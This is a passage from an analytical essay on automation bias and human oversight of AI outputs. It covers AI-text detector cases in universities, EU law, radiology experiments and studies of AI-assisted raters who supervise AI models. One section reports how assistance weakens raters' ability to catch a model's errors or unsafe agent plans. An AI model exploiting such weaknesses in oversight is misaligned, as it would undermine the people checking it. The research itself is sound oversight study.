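A reviewer who acts on a wrong flag can blame the software, but other people may blame the reviewer. By 2016, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over what an automated system did. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it.

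Detectors fit this pattern when the person who formally decides has no practical way to check the flag. A Turnitin spokeswoman told Newsday that the software is "designed to be one, but not the only, tool" for educators. That is sensible advice, but it also means that a teacher who makes a wrong accusation has misused the product. The Melbourne tutor who spoke to Farrago wasn't paid for the time a proper investigation takes, so telling that tutor to use other evidence assigns responsibility without providing the time to carry it out.

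People outside the decision may judge reviewers too harshly as well. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that observers such as managers may overestimate a user's contribution to a result and blame users who were right to trust the system. It also suggests that people who feel they contribute little to a very capable system may interfere more than they should. If a school reprimands a teacher for acting on the one false flag in a hundred, other teachers could easily start ignoring the correct ones.

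At Adelphi University, two staff members each treated the other as the person who had decided a student's AI misconduct case. In November 2024, a history professor gave a zero to an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had scored the essay 100% AI. The university's academic integrity officer then wrote to Newby that the professor "has found you responsible". The next day, the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. The same officer rejected Newby's appeal within two days, adding that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence and reasoning good enough.

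Newby sued. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, decided in January 2026, the New York trial judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, which was the basis for the rest of the case. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser that its code of conduct promised, and had let one person both issue the finding and hear the appeal. Marber also faulted the officer for not considering results from two other detectors, which Newby's parents had used and which both classed the essay as human. One of them, ZeroGPT, is weak evidence for either side because its scores for the Authors Guild's articles were erratic.

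Marber did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate or who wrote the essay, so the ruling is not a verdict on AI detectors, although it is sometimes taken as one.

### Can human oversight make a bad tool look good?

In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that the evidence suggests people are unable to provide the required oversight. If so, the requirement does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe without anyone having to fix it. For example, a school district might buy an untested detector and reassure parents that a teacher always has the final say.

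Under Green's alternative, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then give the public a chance to review the case. For a detector, that might mean a seeded test on local students' work and a trial of whether staff catch the false flags.

I think the best reply to Green is that most of the discouraging experiments test one person looking at a machine's answer and little else. A procedure can bring in evidence that was not available to the machine and give somebody outside the dispute the power to overturn the result. The reviewers of the Commonwealth prize had interviews and drafts to consider, and a month to do it. In Newby's case, a judge could enforce the university's own promises without needing to know how detectors work.

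But the Adelphi case also supports Green. The professor, the officer and the faculty group all let the accusation stand, and it was corrected only 14 months after the professor's report. The family spent a six-figure sum on legal fees, according to Newsday. Few students could afford that to avoid a plagiarism workshop, even though a second finding could have led to Newby's expulsion. Appeals also don't help a writer whose editor sends a polite rejection without mentioning the flag, and they don't catch AI-written essays that nobody flagged.

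So the reply is convincing where the penalty is serious and somebody has the time and authority to reopen the case, but much less so for routine flags. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) makes a similar criticism of American government policy, warning that time pressure and targets can turn human review into routine acceptance.

### Rules of evidence

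The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) is the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales. Guidance in its *Casework note* covers most of the procedural protections that universities elsewhere have adopted piecemeal. The table compares these protections with rules from two universities and the Adelphi ruling.

| Rule | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A score can't be the only evidence | Washington State University | Staff accuse students on a score anyway |
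| Every referral needs other evidence | Australian Catholic University | The other evidence is the same style that triggered the flag |
| The university has to prove its case | OIA | "More likely than not" can be a low bar |
| The student sees the detector's report | OIA | The report gives no way to check the score |
| Someone new hears the appeal | Adelphi ruling | The new person reviews the first decision and never looks at the evidence afresh |

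These rules rest on argument and experience with cases. Controlled comparisons exist for accountability and for instructions to check, but not for these rules. Washington State's records are the nearest thing to a test. Its hearing boards rejected cases that rested on a detector's result alone, so the rule protected students at the hearing but didn't stop staff from accusing them.

The OIA expects universities to decide on the balance of probability, so misconduct must be more likely than not. In the class where AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays, the example detector's flags were right 65% of the time. Taken literally, a flag alone would meet that standard, although it would be wrong about one flagged student in three. A 50% threshold makes sense only if punishing an innocent student is no worse than missing a guilty one. The school in the earlier example, which considered punishing an innocent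 student 20 times as bad, needed a probability of about 95%.

A rule about corroboration therefore protects students more than the standard of proof does. A flag in that class gives odds of a little under 2 to 1 that the student used AI. To reach 20 to 1, the school needs further evidence that is about 11 times as likely to turn up if the student used AI as if they didn't. Invented references could easily be that strong, but an unusually tidy style couldn't, and it may add no evidence if it also triggered the detector.

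Disclosure works only if it gives students enough information to respond. A student shown only "84% AI" can't tell whether the figure is a share of the text or a level of confidence. A useful disclosure would name the product and version, explain the number, give the error rate on similar writing, and include all other evidence the panel plans to use.

### What the ombudsman found

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes the case of an autistic student whose essay was flagged by a detector. The panel also read the essay closely and compared it with the student's other work, as a corroboration rule asks. But it didn't show the student some of those comparisons or properly consider the student's plans and notes, and it gave too few reasons for its decision. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case. The detector had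 flagged another of the student's essays before, and the university had accepted then that no AI was involved.

Interviews can go wrong too. In a second case, the OIA upheld a complaint from an international student whose university had called a viva, an oral examination on the work, after a Turnitin flag. The university shared none of its evidence beforehand and decided from the viva alone that the student had not written the coursework. The student said they had forgotten parts of it because so much time had passed. The examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had done the work, which would have been more useful. A viva held months later partly tests memory, and a student who had studied a chatbot's essay the night before might do well.

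In a third case, a student said in a viva that they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university reported this as an admission of translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the transcript contained no such admission. Once a flag has made AI use seem likely, an ambiguous answer is easy to interpret as a confession. The OIA found that the university had also failed to ask for notes and drafts, as its own procedures said it would. The complaint succeeded only in part, because the university had separate and reasonable grounds for finding that another person had given the student too much help.

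In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) uses these cases to argue that British universities should stop treating detector scores as primary evidence and that regulators should jointly say so. The procedural argument is strong. The statistical argument relies partly on the older 2023 finding that detectors misclassified most essays by second-language writers, whereas GPTZero showed no such bias in the more recent study of admissions essays. Aformeziem also writes that the autistic student had used no AI on either occasion, but the OIA reports only the university's conclusions, and a failure to prove misconduct does not establish that the student used no AI.

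The ombudsman (the OIA) has also rejected some complaints. One came from a student who failed to declare on the submission form that they had used AI in a dissertation, and later told the examiners. Another, listed as "Not Justified", came from an MBA student who ran a marker's feedback through a detector and concluded that AI had written part of it. These are selected cases, and the OIA says it still receives few complaints about AI, so they can't show how often universities get such decisions wrong.

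### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

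Awareness of automation bias is one of the few safeguards in this area that has been tested. After learning how the bias works, students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation but missed just as many events that it failed to announce. If this result carries over to essays, such a warning might protect some falsely flagged students but would do little about AI text that the detector missed. The authority to overrule a score, and enough time to do so, may matter more, but that part of the law rests on argument rather than testing.

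It is uncertain whether Article 14 covers an AI-text detector in a school. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes and systems that detect prohibited behaviour by students "during tests". Software that scans answers typed in an exam hall plausibly falls under the second category, but an essay written at home is harder to call a test. If a detector's score directly lowers the mark, one could argue that the detector helps evaluate learning outcomes, but a vendor would answer that it evaluates authorship.

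The rules also exempt listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the decision. A vendor could say that its score only prompts a conversation. That becomes less true as automation bias increases among the teachers who use the score, so whether the exemption is deserved depends on facts about the users that the vendor may not know. Editors and moderators are mostly outside these rules, because choosing manuscripts and moderating posts are not on the high-risk list.

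None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The earlier date would normally apply to a detector sold to schools as software.

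### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections merely by setting up human review departments, which shifts the burden to reviewers with little power.

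In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman whom a bank had refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain the score it had calculated to predict whether she would repay her debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. Had the court accepted this, the agency could have avoided the rules because it didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't have explained the score.

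AI detectors are used in a similar way. Turnitin supplies a percentage and the university makes the finding, but neither may be able to tell the student why the essay scored 84%. If the ruling extended to such scores, a university that drew strongly on them would need one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and would usually have to offer real human review and a chance to contest the result.

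A court could reject that extension, because the SCHUFA ruling concerned a prediction about a person's behaviour and a lender's decision about a contract, whereas a detector classifies text. However, the court that decided SCHUFA also held in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, which supports the extension.

If courts did apply the test, a university might have to disprove automation bias. Its lawyers would probably start with how often staff overrule the detector, but that number is hard to interpret. A panel that interviewed every student and read every draft would still agree with a very accurate detector nearly every time, and a careless panel might overrule it at random. A dated record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the score, and what evidence they then asked for, would be more informative.

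## Human checking of other AI outputs

In a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without an AI's predictions, which is the kind of record a university would need. The AI, trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays, gave a probability for each of several conditions. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 participants.

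Seeing the AI's probabilities narrowed the gap between the participants' estimates and the AI's by 18%, and only a small minority told the researchers they thought the AI was inaccurate. Yet the participants' average performance didn't improve. According to the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions improved performance when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and worsened it when the probability was in the middle of the scale. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

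When Agarwal and colleagues fitted their evidence-combining formula to these decisions, the best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own. The ideal weight is 1 for both. Underweighting the AI's evidence, known as automation neglect, can't explain the harm by itself. The harm most likely arose because the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

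In an invented example, 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on an X-ray puts the chance at 20%. The AI gives 30%, which looks like new evidence because it is three times the base rate, and with the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 30%. But if X-rays with that shadow tend to score 30% whether or not the patient is ill, the AI's score adds no information and the estimate should have stayed at 20%. A teacher who finds an essay suspiciously smooth and then sees a middling detector score could make the same mistake.

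Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and neither experience nor skill reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given these habits, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, and the physician Eric Topol have since written an editorial arguing for separate roles for radiologists and AI. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society whose journal published the editorial.

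### Wrong suggestions about scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, shows the dependence more clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The results in the table are taken from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

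| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of each gap could be due to correct suggestions helping readers rather than wrong ones misleading them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include an unaided comparison, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks, some of which were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced ones it stayed at 19. With so few readers, the last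 result can't establish that experience prevents automation bias, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were clearly susceptible to it.

An AI can also make people more confident without giving them a new reason to be. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed a rating gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement.

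### How both results can be true

Radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have, while radiologists in a mammography experiment made obvious errors by following the AI. These findings are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all cases, whereas the mammography study reported results separately for correct and incorrect AI suggestions.

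Suppose a radiologist working alone is right about 80 of 100 patients, and an AI is right about 90. The radiologist starts using the AI. On the 90 patients where the AI is right, the radiologist's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and on the other ten it falls from 80% to 62%, so the total is still 80. The radiologist has gained nothing on average, having made far too little use of the AI's correct answers and been badly misled by its wrong ones. To show both problems, a study would have to report overall accuracy as well as accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong.

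The form of the advice probably matters too. A reader can adopt a BI-RADS category as it stands, but still has to make a decision when given a probability of 30%. The mammography study also built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 30% of the rest wrong, a combination that would be unusual in a working product. Agarwal and colleagues used a real AI's errors and showed participants 50 example patients beforehand.

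Reliance on AI flags can change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used records from a hospital system to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags at first and 12% by the second year. Individuals ranged from rejecting half of the flags to accepting nearly all of them.

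The radiologists may have learned that the software deserved more trust, or they may have stopped looking for its mistakes, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency predicts. Agreement rates can't show which. Diagnostic speed stayed stable, which is mild evidence against hasty checking. Patient mortality didn't change either, but it is too coarse a measure to reveal a modest number of extra errors. Either way, a school that tests in the first term how its staff treat flags shouldn't assume the result still holds a year later.

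### Confident wrong answers

Radiologists can check an AI's output against their training. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people who had very little to go on. They asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

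When nothing was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people who could see its advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People without the AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with 1% to 6% for people with it.

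People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice replaced some right answers instead of only adding answers where people had none. This doesn't show that AI advice is harmful in general, since the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. The near disappearance of "I don't know" may matter more for reviewers. It happened whether people asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. But Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether it also happens with an AI that is usually right, when answering more often would be sensible.

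In some conditions, participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. With these incentives, they asked for advice less often and overruled it more, and in one experiment the accuracy of people with the AI rose from 11% to 16%. But they still declined to answer no more than 8% of the questions, although they could decline every one. Adding an "uncertain" button beside a detector score may therefore not be enough to make teachers use it. For a teacher, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to ask for drafts before deciding.

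In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

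In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves.

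The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it also includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. Access to the chatbot still helped overall. It was right about half the time, so people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles. At these rates, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. The students in Skitka's flight simulator were also better off with an aid, even though it sometimes badly misled them.

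Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle raised the share of wrong AI answers they rejected from 20% to 42%. They also accepted slightly more of the AI's right answers (92%, up from 88%), so they became more discerning, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Payment alone didn't help the radiologists and helped only a little on the film questions, so feedback is the more likely cause, though the tasks differ a great deal.

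Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with chatbots that were always right or always wrong. Participants relied heavily on the chatbots from the beginning and cut back only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They also followed chatbots more often than human advisers (83% compared with 65%).

### When a pair beats its better half

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did better when the task was to create something. Combinations tended to gain when people were more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate.

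A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. An ordinary reader working with a leading detector is in the unfavourable position, because the task is a decision and the detector is more accurate than the reader. But the meta-analysis used each experiment's own measure of performance, usually accuracy, and a school may reasonably accept more misses in exchange for fewer false accusations.

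The experiments in the meta-analysis predate current models. Two larger projects from 2026 provide newer evidence, both on the supervision of AI systems. Companies use human ratings of model answers to train their models, so a rater's mistakes can become part of a model's behaviour. As answers have become longer and harder to judge, researchers have tried giving raters AI assistants.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions that included difficult science, long documents and spotting deception. Choosing between the human and AI answers based on how confident each was gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which items those were.

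Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mostly from questions where the AI's suggestion was right, and people did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which both people and AI made mistakes, so that each could correct the other. The two were about equally accurate overall, with groups of three raters right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures to decide whose answer to use, but on average this was slightly less accurate than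 relying on the more accurate source alone.

Assistance made the raters less useful as a check. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second method, in which Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in most of them, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on Gemini's wrong answers from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and may not measure the effect of the assistance alone.

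The same pattern appeared in a task resembling moderation, in which raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They recognised 89.7% of one set of unsafe plans without help, and 81.2% or 84.9% with help, depending on the method. A school that measured only its teachers' overall accuracy with a detector could conclude that the detector had done no harm, even if the teachers were catching far fewer of its mistakes.

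The project's results are also useful for choosing between a second detector and a human reader. The two AI models' errors correlated more with each other (0.60) than either model's did with human errors (0.41). The people in the study answered without assistance, and text detectors' errors may overlap more or less than those of chatbots.

### Showing evidence or a verdict

Google DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight" when AI helps people supervise AI systems, including ones that may become more capable than the people checking them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, which raters classified as accurate or not. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

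On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide just those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. (The later fact-checking experiment, in which software decided the clear cases, used the same idea.) Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could still help people with the low-confidence sentences by varying which parts of its output they saw.

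| What raters saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| The same, with a confidence score as well | 84% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

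Showing raters just the quotations was the only form of help that improved their decisions when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they copied more right answers, but they also copied errors that cancelled the gain. With the quotations and a majority vote of raters on the hard sentences, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. This is one of the few cases in which people working with an AI clearly beat the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

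A verdict shown by itself did not significantly increase errors, but a verdict shown with reasoning or a confidence score did. Many detectors show a confidence score with their verdicts. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations may also have looked safer than they were, because the AI could find a sound source and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. Raters then saw good evidence even though the verdict was wrong.

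When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, now more practised, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and seeing the full output with a confidence score made raters less accurate. If the same applies to judging authorship, seeing a score first could hurt the accuracy of skilled readers, such as the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study, more than that of ordinary teachers.

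### Facts, diagnoses and authorship

A quotation helps a fact-checker because it can settle whether a sentence is true, but a detector's highlighted sentences can't settle who wrote an essay. A closer equivalent to the quotation would be a tool that gives no score and instead lists nonexistent references or long passages that appeared in the document all at once. The DeepMind results are a good reason to test such a tool against an ordinary detector report.

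In this respect, judging authorship is more like reading a chest X-ray, for which even the researchers had to rely on expert opinion. The radiologists' mistakes may therefore be the best guide to the mistakes a careful teacher would make and to the harm from middling scores. A school could hide scores in the middle of the scale, since they carry little information and are easy to mistake for independent support.

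No one in these experiments had to accuse anybody. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm orders another test, and a puzzle-solver who accepts a wrong answer misses, at most, a 20-cent bonus and an entry in a $20 lottery. Following the AI was also the easier option, whereas a teacher who follows a flag has to confront a student. People followed 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, but that figure is probably too high an estimate for formal accusations, because judges in the lie-detection experiment ignored most accusing verdicts. It may be more accurate for decisions that nobody has to defend, such as an editor's polite rejection or a slightly lower mark.

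The AI in these studies was also wrong far more often than a leading detector is on unaided human prose. The mammography suggestions were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten, Shaw and Nave's chatbot about half the time, and the film advice nearly always. These rates let researchers see how people respond to errors, but a school can't use them to predict how many errors it will have. In the earlier class of 1,000 essays, the detector wrongly flagged nine students. If teachers followed 80% of wrong flags, about seven of those students would face an accusation. Better training that halved that share would spare three or four of them, while a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would spare six even if teachers still followed 80% of wrong flags.
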